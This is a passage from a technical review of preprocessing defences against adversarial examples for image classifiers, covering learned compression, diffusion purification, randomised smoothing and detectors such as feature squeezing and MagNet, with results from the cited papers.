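Räber and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers. The 400-step attack then gave 79.22% at 4/255 and 76.58% at 16/255, so the codec's gradient was no more useful to the attack than random numbers.

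### Does realism hide gradients too?

*Keep It Real* states in its abstract that gradient masking does not explain why realistic codecs resist attack. The evidence mostly supports this claim but is weaker than the abstract suggests.

Unlike Hyperprior, high-realism CRDR fell to 1.30% accuracy after 400 attack steps at 16/255, so its gradients contain real information. Räber and colleagues also argue that because changing the budget does not affect masking, accuracy at smaller budgets must be genuine. But an attack with poor gradients may still find adversarial examples at a large budget, where there are many, and miss the rarer ones at a small budget.

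They also plotted how the loss varies around images on which a 100-step attack had succeeded, since a jagged loss surface can trap an attack. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. Adding the codec therefore made the loss vary about six times as much, but higher realism didn't make the surface more jagged. Räber and colleagues concede that both versions may mask gradients to some degree. The plots may understate this masking because they include only successful attacks, where the gradients evidently worked.

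Other evidence comes from comparing attacks that use true gradients with attacks that use substitutes. Against high-realism CRDR at 4/255, white-box PGD with the true gradient reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 35.88%, compared with 47.62% using the imitating network and 56.36% using the identity. But at 16/255 the imitating network produced the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for the true gradient. Räber and colleagues attribute this to increased masking on unusual inputs.

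A simpler explanation is that the attack with the imitating network took 100 steps, while white-box PGD took ten. In the test on 5,000 images, where white-box PGD also took 100 steps, it reduced accuracy at 16/255 to 2.54%, lower than with the imitating network. True gradients then give the stronger attack at every budget tested, which supports Räber and colleagues' main claim.

The attack that changes β, however, shows that high realism seems to make the true gradient slightly less useful to an attacker. With ResNet-50 at 8/255, gradients taken at high-realism CRDR's own setting of β = 5.12 reduced accuracy to 24.32%, while gradients taken at β = 0.64 reduced it to 21.18%. For the ViT, the same change reduced accuracy from 17.02% to 13.86%. For the low-realism version, no other value of β improved on the defence's own gradient. Räber and colleagues ran this attack for only ten steps, and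 combining it with 400 steps could lower the figure of 6.46% further.

The repeated-compression tests described earlier also point to some masking in CRDR, as Räber and colleagues acknowledge. On balance, masking seems to explain a small part of the advantage of high realism. Tests with a score-based attack would help determine how large that part is.

### Adding a codec to an adversarially trained classifier

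Räber and colleagues added the codec CRDR, at high quality and high realism, to eleven adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Accuracy fell for all eleven, both on clean images and at every budget. It fell by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points on clean images, 3.9 to 6.0 at 4/255 and 5.1 to 7.8 at 8/255. If the codec removed perturbations that the classifiers would otherwise have to withstand, adding it should have helped.

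They offer two explanations. Compression may discard features that robust classifiers have learned to use. Or the classifiers may have overfitted to clean ImageNet photographs and ones with PGD noise, neither of which resembles CRDR's output. Further adversarial training on CRDR's reconstructions would distinguish between the two, because accuracy should recover only under the second explanation.

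Both explanations also cast doubt on the benefit of realism for ordinary classifiers. If a codec's output looked fully natural and kept the details needed for classification, a robust classifier should lose very little accuracy on clean images. The loss under attack was larger, so the codec may also be helping the attacker, for example by adding weaknesses to exploit alongside the classifier's.

Adversarial training alone gives much higher accuracy than CRDR. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench at a budget of 4/255, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 46.69%. The most robust model, MeanSparse Swin-L, had 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under attack. Räber and colleagues measured 65.12% for the same model with PGD, so AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, lowered its accuracy by only about three points more.

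The leaderboard may understate current robustness because its newest entry is from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims to have beaten the previous L∞ record by 11.4% with a very large vision transformer trained on a dataset of about a billion images.

These classifiers are much larger than ResNet-50, so architecture explains some of their lead over CRDR. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues is a closer match. Räber and colleagues cite 62.42% clean accuracy for it and 33.20% under PGD at 4/255. CRDR's ten-step result of 35.88% looks slightly better at almost the same clean accuracy, but its 400-step result of 19.22% is much worse. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models averaged 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same architecture, less than half the drop that high-realism CRDR caused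 for ResNet-50.

### Attacks on the codec itself

A learned codec is a second network that an attacker can target. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (Liang, Pun and Lin, 2026) describes four aims for such attacks. An attacker can make the compressed file much larger, ruin the reconstruction, steer it towards a different picture, or cause errors in a system that uses the reconstruction, such as a classifier.

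Liang and colleagues attacked several undefended neural codecs with 400 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value in the input by at most 16 levels out of 255. The reconstructions had an average quality of 9.90 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 82 levels per pixel value. File size reached an average of 18 bits per pixel, three quarters of the uncompressed size.

Räber and colleagues' 20-step attack on CRDR's reconstruction error left ResNet-50 with 36.68% accuracy at 16/255 with the high-realism version of the codec. The attack may have been too short to show how badly the codec can fail, though the codecs in the two papers differ.

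To defend a codec, Liang and colleagues use the fact that its input is also its target output. The defender doesn't need the clean image to notice that a reconstruction has gone wrong. Before compressing an image x′, their method looks for a small correction δ that lowers:

r(E(x′ + δ)) + λ · d(x′, G(x′ + δ))

Here G(x′ + δ) is the output of the whole codec. An attack may need hundreds of steps to find an input on which the codec fails, but one or two corrective steps usually brought the codec back to normal behaviour. Under the same 400-step attack, with an attacker who knew about the correction, a single corrective step reduced the typical error to about 15 levels and the file size to just under 12 bits per pixel. Attackers who used exact gradients through the correction did about as well as those who used BPDA, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

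In a white-box attack at 8/255 that used the codec to mislead a classifier, the correction raised accuracy from 0.4% to 28.1%. But the method rewards a codec for reproducing its input faithfully, including any perturbation aimed at the classifier, which a defensive codec has to remove. Making the codec harder to fool could therefore make it worse at filtering out such perturbations, and an attacker could then concentrate on the classifier behind it.

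## Does restoring with a diffusion model do better?

Diffusion purification degrades the image with random noise instead of compressing it, then restores it with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They expected it to beat GAN-based defences because diffusion models generate better and more varied images.

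### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, its developers add Gaussian noise of many different strengths to clean images and teach a network to predict the noise. An image generator of this type starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. DiffPure starts from the input image x′ and adds only a moderate amount of noise:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x′ + √(1 − α(t*)) · η

α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

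Here η is standard Gaussian noise, t* is a noise level between 0 and 1, and β(s) is the rate at which noise is added at level s. The image is unchanged at t* = 0, where α is 1, and almost nothing of it remains at t* = 1.

The reverse process then runs from t* back to 0:

dx = −½ β(t) · [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

Since t decreases, dt is negative. s(x, t) is the network's estimate of the score, the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable. Each step moves the image in that direction, reverses some of the shrinking by √α, and adds a little fresh noise, dw. An ordinary classifier then labels the finished image. Like the GANs in *(Compress and Restore)N*, the diffusion model is trained only on clean images.

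Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for most of their CIFAR-10 tests. With a common noise schedule, this gives an α of about 0.90. Diffusion models normally scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so the noise has a typical size of about 41 levels out of 255, five times an attack budget of 8 levels.

### How much noise is enough?

Nie and colleagues argue that noise makes clean and adversarial images harder to tell apart. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to level t, and q_t the distribution of adversarial images after the same noising. They prove that:

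∂/∂t D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when distributions are identical and grows as their samples become easier to tell apart. More noise therefore always brings the two distributions closer, until they coincide. With enough noise, the restorer would receive nearly the same kinds of input in both cases.

The theorem doesn't show that the distributions are close at the noise levels that DiffPure uses. If an attack moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the noisy clean image and the noisy adversarial image at t* = 0.1 are still about ten standard deviations apart along the direction of the perturbation. Anyone who knew the perturbation could tell them apart almost every time. The noise hides the change in any one pixel, but it mostly cancels over thousands of pixels, as in the linear model described earlier. An attacker needs only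 one image, so this comparison matters even though whole distributions of images may overlap more than this pair.

More noise also destroys more of the picture. A second theorem limits the distance between the clean image x and the restored image x̂ with high probability, provided that the score estimate stays within a fixed size:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ

δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*. The last two terms grow with t*, so Nie and colleagues use the bound to argue against too much noise. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, when the defence does nothing, and it never falls below the size of the perturbation. It therefore gives no reason to believe that the restored image is closer to the clean one than the attacked image was.

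In experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise level t* grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Lee and Kim (2023) point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that training only on clean data leaves a developer with no adversarial examples, and so no proper way to check which noise level is best.

### DiffPure's first results and a better attack

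Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images per dataset, using AutoAttack with EOT over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture, without extra training data, had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, ResNet-50 had 40.93% robust accuracy with DiffPure, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained version.

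DiffPure also seemed to handle unfamiliar attacks better. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained on L∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy against them but only 4.8% against an attack that shifts pixel positions slightly. DiffPure kept 70.0% and 55.0%, respectively.

In one of the original experiments, Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They attributed the difference to randomness protecting the classifier, but randomness could equally have been weakening the attack, as it may have done in Ferrari's tests.

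Computing gradients through DiffPure is also difficult. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can require more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and stores almost nothing. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

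A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so Lee and Kim backpropagated through a shortened "surrogate" process and tested the resulting images on the real defence. Their PGD attack took 200 steps on CIFAR-10, with 20 random draws per step, and they averaged the results over five runs on 512 images. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255, with the AutoAttack result from Nie and colleagues for comparison.

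| Attack, all with EOT | Source of gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | A stand-in for the defence | 81.45% |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack (Nie and colleagues) | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

Better gradients alone made the PGD attack 27.5 points more effective. AutoAttack, which usually beats PGD against adversarially trained classifiers, was almost 17 points weaker than PGD here. AutoAttack has a version for defences that use randomness, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that Nie and colleagues sometimes found it less effective than the standard version.

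Lee and Kim tested the images on the real defence, so errors in the surrogate gradients could have weakened the attack but not exaggerated its success. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) also question the earlier evaluations of DiffPure for relying on weak adaptive attacks.

### Staying close to the input preserves the attack

Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a diffusion defence that steers the restored image towards the input to keep the original content. This guidance can also preserve any adversarial perturbation in the input. They tried GDMP with two measures of similarity on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 8/255.

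| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance by structural similarity added six points of clean accuracy but removed most of the robustness, as attacks with better gradients showed. A developer who tested only with BPDA would have seen almost no loss of robustness and chosen this guidance.

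Lee and Kim then built their own defence, which adds and removes noise eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last two, and combines the predictions from ten complete runs. On CIFAR-10, it kept 55.82% accuracy under their PGD attack, nine points more than DiffPure but ten points less than the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture (66.01%). On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 42.15%, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure and 39.11% for the best of three adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Both diffusion defences had a clean accuracy of about 71%, compared with 63.86% for the most accurate of those classifiers.

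The ImageNet comparison is the best evidence for diffusion purification in these tests, but the attack used only 20 steps. High-realism CRDR, the neural codec, lost almost half of its measured accuracy at the same budget when the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 400. Räber and colleagues add that Lee and Kim tested their new defence only with the attack that had broken the old one, and did not design an attack specific to the new defence's structure.

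Purification did not help classifiers that were already robust. An adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.03% to 58.24% when a diffusion model purified its inputs with 100 noising steps, and to 52.97% with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from the same combination when they tested it with AutoAttack and the adjoint method. CRDR also made robust ImageNet classifiers worse, so the problem is not limited to one type of restorer.

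### How many times may the attacker try?

A random defence can give the same image different labels on different occasions. Suppose that a certain adversarial example fools the system on 10% of queries. A test that submits it once will usually record a failed attack. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a much better chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Ordinary robust accuracy does not measure this risk. If every image fails on 10% of queries, a single-query test gives 90% accuracy, but only 35% of images are classified correctly on all of ten independent queries. If one image in ten always fails and the others never do, accuracy is 90% whether each image is queried once or ten times. A tester has to query each image repeatedly to find out which case applies.

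Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, therefore evaluate each image N times. Write A(i, j) = 1 if the i-th purification of image j leads to a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. For S images, the stricter score is:

worst-case robust accuracy = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ A(i, j)

An image counts as correctly classified only if all N purifications give the right label. N is typically 10, to represent a system such as a login page that blocks a user after ten attempts. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) objects that many spam and phishing filters keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can keep trying.

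The stricter score also counts errors that the attacker did not cause. A defence that mislabels clean images on 10% of queries, independently, would label only 35% of them correctly on all ten queries. Reporting the same ten-query score for clean images would show how much of the loss comes from the attack.

### Stronger attacks on purification

Wang and colleagues also changed how the attacker uses random draws. A perturbation that fools the classifier in one draw may fail in another, so the direction EOT gets by averaging over draws may work for neither. They concentrated on the draws that look most vulnerable and reported effective attacks within 10 to 30 steps.

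Kassis and colleagues instead blame faulty gradients for much of the robustness reported earlier, including in *DiffHammer*. To save memory, several attacks store only the partly restored images and recompute each denoising step when they need its gradient. This can give exact gradients, but Kassis and colleagues found errors in the existing implementations. For example, a widely used library rounded the time steps slightly, so the recomputed step could differ from the original. Attacks on guided defences such as GDMP also ignored the gradient that passes through the guidance.

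They corrected these errors and averaged over up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. When they counted any failure among repeated purifications as a success for the attacker, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. They also report that DiffHammer and *DiffAttack* (2023), both designed for diffusion defences, were less effective than standard attacks with correct gradients.

Kassis and colleagues argue that these defences fail because the score network is itself open to attack. The usual case for purification assumes that the network behaves correctly, so that its output is always a natural image. They prove that an attacker with accurate gradients optimises the whole restoration process and can make the diffusion model produce images that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker changes only the input, not the network's weights. They explain how such an attack works, but not how small a perturbation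 it needs.

#### Voting over several restorations

A defender can restore the image several times and take the most common label. If each restoration independently fails 10% of the time, a vote of 11 copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting stops helping once the attacker makes most restorations fail. At a failure rate of 60%, the vote is wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single restoration. The defender also has to run the diffusion model 11 times per image.

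Kassis and colleagues found that voting gave diffusion purification partial robustness against attacks with ordinary budgets. They adapted a technique for attacking image watermarks. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes across many neighbouring pixels, and these survive the noise better than changes to single pixels. The attack reduced robust accuracy to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with voting.

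That attack limits the change with measures of visual similarity rather than an L∞ budget, so its results are not directly comparable with those at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) repeats the attack on CIFAR-10 with 64 images, 100 steps and 20 draws per step, and averages the results over three trials. Both a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a defence that denoises in a single step scored 0.0%. *TARO* proposes another diffusion defence that remains much more robust in the same test, but no outside group seems to have attacked it yet.

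Not all new defences are evaluated with these stronger tests. *NADD* (2026) still uses Lee and Kim's 2023 procedure, with 20 draws per step and 200 steps on CIFAR-10 or 20 steps on ImageNet. It describes the surrogate process as the most precise approximation of the gradient.

### A test on 64 images

Räber and colleagues attacked Lee and Kim's defence on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit in the original test. They first tried BPDA with a network trained to imitate the diffusion model. On 100 images, accuracy was 68% without the attack and 69% with it. The imitation probably failed because the diffusion model's output varies so much from one run to the next. This experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours.

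They then ran 100 steps of PGD with EOT on a weakened version of the defence with only nine diffusion steps, which let them compute gradients through all of it. They started with 64 images that the system classified correctly and checked every image after each PGD step.

| Measure | Share of the 64 images | Multiplied by 70.7% clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over steps 50 to 100 | 28.1% | 19.9% |
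| Lowest accuracy at any step | 21.9% | 15.5% |
| Never misclassified in 100 steps | 14.1% | 10.0% |

The gap between 28.1% and 14.1% again comes from how the images are counted. Many images that the system labelled correctly at one step had failed at another. Some of those failures may be chance errors, since an image with a 2% failure rate has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent checks.

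Räber and colleagues describe the 19.9% as only slightly higher than the accuracy of high-realism CRDR. But CRDR's accuracy after the same number of steps at the same budget was 8.86%, less than half as high. CRDR gives the same output every time, so an attacker who retries gains nothing from chance. The fairer comparison for an attacker who can retry is 10.0%, which is close to CRDR's accuracy. The 28.1% comes from only 64 images, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way. The full defence might do better than the weakened one.

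The attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors, or 16 images per processor per day. At that rate, attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take one processor more than eight years. This much computation discourages testing, but it doesn't stop an attacker who needs to succeed with only one image.

The defender also needs a lot of computation. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's full defence takes over an hour to process 100 images on an RTX 3090, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds and the ResNet-50 classifier half a second. At Lee and Kim's speed, a website that checks a million uploads a day would need more than 400 such cards to restore them.

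### Guarantees from denoised smoothing

Noise can also provide something that none of these attacks can overturn, a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the underlying method, randomised smoothing, in 2019. Denoised smoothing adds a restorer, so that the classifier doesn't need training on noisy images. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel value.
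2. Restore every copy and classify it.
3. Return the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy, restored copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 size below the following radius can change the result:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the formula guarantees a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 90%, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

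The guarantee holds because a small perturbation only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and the old and new distributions largely overlap. In the worst case, a perturbation of size d lowers the probability of the original label from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With d = 0.2 in the example, it falls from 90% to about 68%, so the original label is still the most likely. The argument relies only on the noise, so it holds however badly the restorer or the classifier behaves.

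The defender has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies, which also limits the radius. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A exceeds 99.3%. With σ = 0.25, that certifies a radius of 0.62. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 0.95. More noise would allow a larger radius but would also make the images harder to classify.

Chen et al. (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, certify more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L2 perturbations below 0.25, and more than 70% below 0.5. Their system uses a diffusion model to estimate how probable the noisy image is under each class and picks the label from those estimates. Because it does not restore images for a separate classifier, the figures show what smoothing can achieve with diffusion models but not what a restorer would achieve.

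These certified perturbations are much smaller than the ones in most attacks. An L2 size of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3 levels, while changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 size of 1.74. An attack beyond the certified radius can succeed without contradicting the guarantee. Kassis and colleagues also object that the certified perturbations are too small, and add that processing thousands of copies per image takes too much computation for most uses.

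DiffPure has no certificate when it classifies a single restoration of an image. A vote over many runs would have one, because each run begins by adding Gaussian noise. Dividing DiffPure's noising formula by √α gives a σ of about 0.17 for t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, so even a p_A of 99% would certify a radius of only 0.39.

Deterministic compression has no such certificate because it produces one output per image, with no probabilities that change gradually. Rounding can enlarge a tiny change, and nothing in the method limits how much the enlarged change affects the restorer and classifier. The guarantee that rounding gives for black-and-white digits does not carry over to photographs. Choosing the quality factor at random does not solve the problem, because a small change to the image could affect the label at every quality factor. Adding Gaussian noise before compression and voting over many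 noisy copies could provide a certificate, but it would come from the noise and the vote, and would hold for any compressor.

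## Can preprocessing expose an attack?

A preprocessing defence that cannot undo an attack might still expose it. An automatic detector could flag the image so that the system refuses to label it, or the defence could force the attacker to make changes that a person can see. Ferrari and colleagues also count such visible changes as a success.

### Comparing two predictions

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, classify each image twice, once as it arrives and once after a simple transformation, which they call a squeezer. Their squeezers round pixel values to fewer bits, replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or average similar patches from across the image. A large difference between the two predictions suggests an attack. If pₖ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k, and g is the squeezer, then:

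score = Σₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(g(x))|

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when each gives all its probability to a different class. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues flagged any image scoring above about 1.14. The invented probabilities below show how this works for a picture of a dog, with only three classes.

| Picture | Dog, cat, frog before squeezing | Dog, cat, frog after squeezing | Score |
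|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90%, 7%, 3% | 85%, 10%, 5% | 0.10 |
| Attacked; squeezing removes the perturbation | 3%, 95%, 2% | 80%, 15%, 5% | 1.60 |
| Attacked with low confidence; squeezing restores the label | 40%, 55%, 5% | 60%, 35%, 5% | 0.40 |
| Attacked; the perturbation survives | 3%, 95%, 2% | 5%, 92%, 3% | 0.06 |

The detector flags only the second picture. It misses the third because a score of 1.14 requires 57 percentage points of probability to move between classes, and only 20 did. It misses the fourth because the classifier makes the same mistake with and without squeezing. This kind of detector therefore depends on the squeezer disrupting the attack, just as a purification defence does.

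However, the detector is harder to fool than a classifier that sees only squeezed images. Suppose a squeezer turns every value below 0.5 black and the rest white. An attacker could submit a picture made only of the values 0.49 and 0.51, which looks plain grey but squeezes into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. Xu and colleagues expect their detector to catch this trick easily, presumably because the classifier responds differently to the grey picture and its squeezed version. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) also warns that using only the squeezed prediction may give attackers new opportunities.

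### Detection rates and false alarms

Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the clean images used to set it. They needed no adversarial examples for this step, but they did use attack results to choose the best combination of squeezers. They then tested the detectors on other images, against attackers who did not know about the detectors.

| Dataset | Successful adversarial examples flagged | Clean images flagged |
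|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The detection rates behind these averages vary widely between attacks. On ImageNet, the detector flagged 98% of examples from one L∞ version of C&W, but only 64% from BIM and 43% from FGSM. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 55% from BIM and 21% from FGSM. Six of the nine ImageNet attacks were versions of C&W, so the ImageNet average mostly reflects attacks that the detector catches well.

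Xu and colleagues suspect that BIM and FGSM examples are harder to detect because their perturbations are larger and survive squeezing. Even these perturbations were small by current standards. On ImageNet, BIM changed each value by about 1/255 and FGSM by about 2/255.

False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 1% of 10,000 images were adversarial, the ImageNet detector would flag about 86 of the 100 attacked images and 825 of the 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, detection of successful attacks fell from 84.53% to 61.88%.

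### Rejecting some images and repairing others

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines detection with restoration. It trains autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on clean images alone. An autoencoder should reproduce an image badly if it differs from the training data, so MagNet rejects any image with a large reconstruction error. It passes the remaining images through an autoencoder called the reformer, which is meant to remove small perturbations before classification.

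On CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's predictions for the image and its reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does. The difference can be hard to detect when the predictions are very confident, so MagNet divides the classifier's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose two classes have raw scores of 20 and 10 before reconstruction, and 20 and 15 afterwards. Without the division, the first class's probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. With T = 10, it falls from 73% to 62%.

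Meng and Chen set each detector to reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images on MNIST, and 0.5% or 1% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. For attacked images, they counted a result as correct if MagNet rejected the image or labelled it correctly. The CIFAR-10 results below are for attackers who knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters.

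| Attack | Perturbation size (values from 0 to 1) | Correct without MagNet | Correct with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ of 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| BIM | L2 of 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| BIM | L2 of 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| C&W | L2, no set budget | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| C&W | L∞, no set budget | 0.0% | 83.0% |

MagNet did better against the larger BIM perturbation, probably because it was easier for the detectors to spot. Meng and Chen saw a similar pattern when they made C&W favour the wrong class by a wider margin. The reformer handled the weakest examples and the detectors caught the strongest. MagNet's performance dipped in between but stayed above 80%.

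MagNet's results combine rejections with correct labels, so they cannot be compared directly with robust accuracy or with the detection rates for feature squeezing. Xu and colleagues therefore tested both detectors on the same adversarial examples, with matching false-alarm rates. On MNIST, MagNet flagged 95.61% of successful attacks and feature squeezing flagged 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, MagNet flagged 50.46% and feature squeezing flagged 61.88%.

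MagNet is also less effective against some attackers who don't know it is in use. The EAD attack limits the L1 distance, the total size of the changes to the pixel values. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites earlier evidence that MagNet is less effective against EAD than against L2 attacks. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines this weakness in more detail.

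### Attackers who know about the detector

Meng and Chen also tested attackers who knew MagNet's parameters. When they ran C&W through the reformer and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. They removed the detectors for this test because the attack could handle only one network.

Meng and Chen proposed training eight autoencoders for MagNet and choosing one at random for each image. When an attack targeted one of the eight, accuracy was about 81%. This figure mostly reflects the chance that MagNet chose a different autoencoder. Accuracy was almost zero when it used the targeted one and about 92.5% when it used another, and seven eighths of 92.5% is about 81%. The attack also stopped as soon as the label changed, so its examples were only just misclassified and were less likely to work against another autoencoder. They did not test an attack such as expectation over transformation (EOT),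 which would try to defeat all eight at once.

Carlini and Wagner reported later in 2017 that they could defeat MagNet with only slightly larger perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, from the same year, they bypassed ten other detection methods.

To get past feature squeezing, an attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and whose score stays below the threshold. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did this by adding the score to the C&W objective. Xu and colleagues report that this attack succeeded every time against an earlier version of their detector. They then ran it on 100 MNIST images against a newer version with a much lower threshold, and it succeeded on 68%.

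The attack had no limit on perturbation size, so its failures are a warning sign of masked gradients. The attack probably got stuck because it had no gradient through the step that rounds pixels to black or white. It relied on random restarts, since BPDA was not published until the following year.

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the detector unpredictable by choosing the cutoff between black and white at random, usually close to 0.5. The attacker responded by targeting cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The table gives the attack's success rate, again with no limit on the perturbation.

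| Detector's cutoff | Cutoffs targeted | Any wrong label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 68% | 24% |
| Random | 0.5 | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Random | 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 46.5% | 28.5% |

The attack regained much of its lost success by targeting three cutoffs. When it aimed for the least likely label, it did slightly better than it had against the fixed detector. Randomness mainly protected the detector from attackers who didn't account for it.

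Many of the successful images were badly distorted, and Xu and colleagues argue that people would find them suspicious. When they limited the change to each pixel to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded on at most 1% of images. But they appear to have shrunk finished perturbations to fit the limit, which can make an attack fail. An attacker under the same limit would search within it from the start, as PGD does. MNIST is also unusually easy to defend, because most of its pixels are far from the cutoff. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

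### Why robust detection is hard

Detection looks easier than classification because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two problems are closely related. Suppose that a system labels a clean image x correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. It can then be turned into a classifier that is robust at half that budget:

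1. Take an input x′ that may differ from x by up to ε/2.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the label that the system gives to that image.

The search always finds an image, because x itself is within range and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so if the system accepts the image, its label must be correct.

This classifier needs too much computation for anyone to run. With a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives as many as 9³⁰⁷² candidates. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast robust detector where no fast robust classifier exists.

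The theorem is still a useful check on detection claims. MagNet correctly handled 86.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and every FGSM example at a budget of 0.050. If no attack at that budget did better than FGSM, the search would give a classifier with about 87% robust accuracy at 0.025, or roughly 6/255. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in the same year had 45.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. A few small autoencoders were unlikely to produce such a large improvement, so the more likely explanation was that the attack was weak.

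### Does the defence make attacks visible?

Ferrari and colleagues claim that *(Compress and Restore)N* forces an attacker to distort the image heavily. They say the perturbations form small cross-shaped patterns, which they consider easier to spot than the more uniform noise produced by attacks on plain JPEG. They support these claims with example images, but report no test of whether people or an automatic detector notice the patterns.

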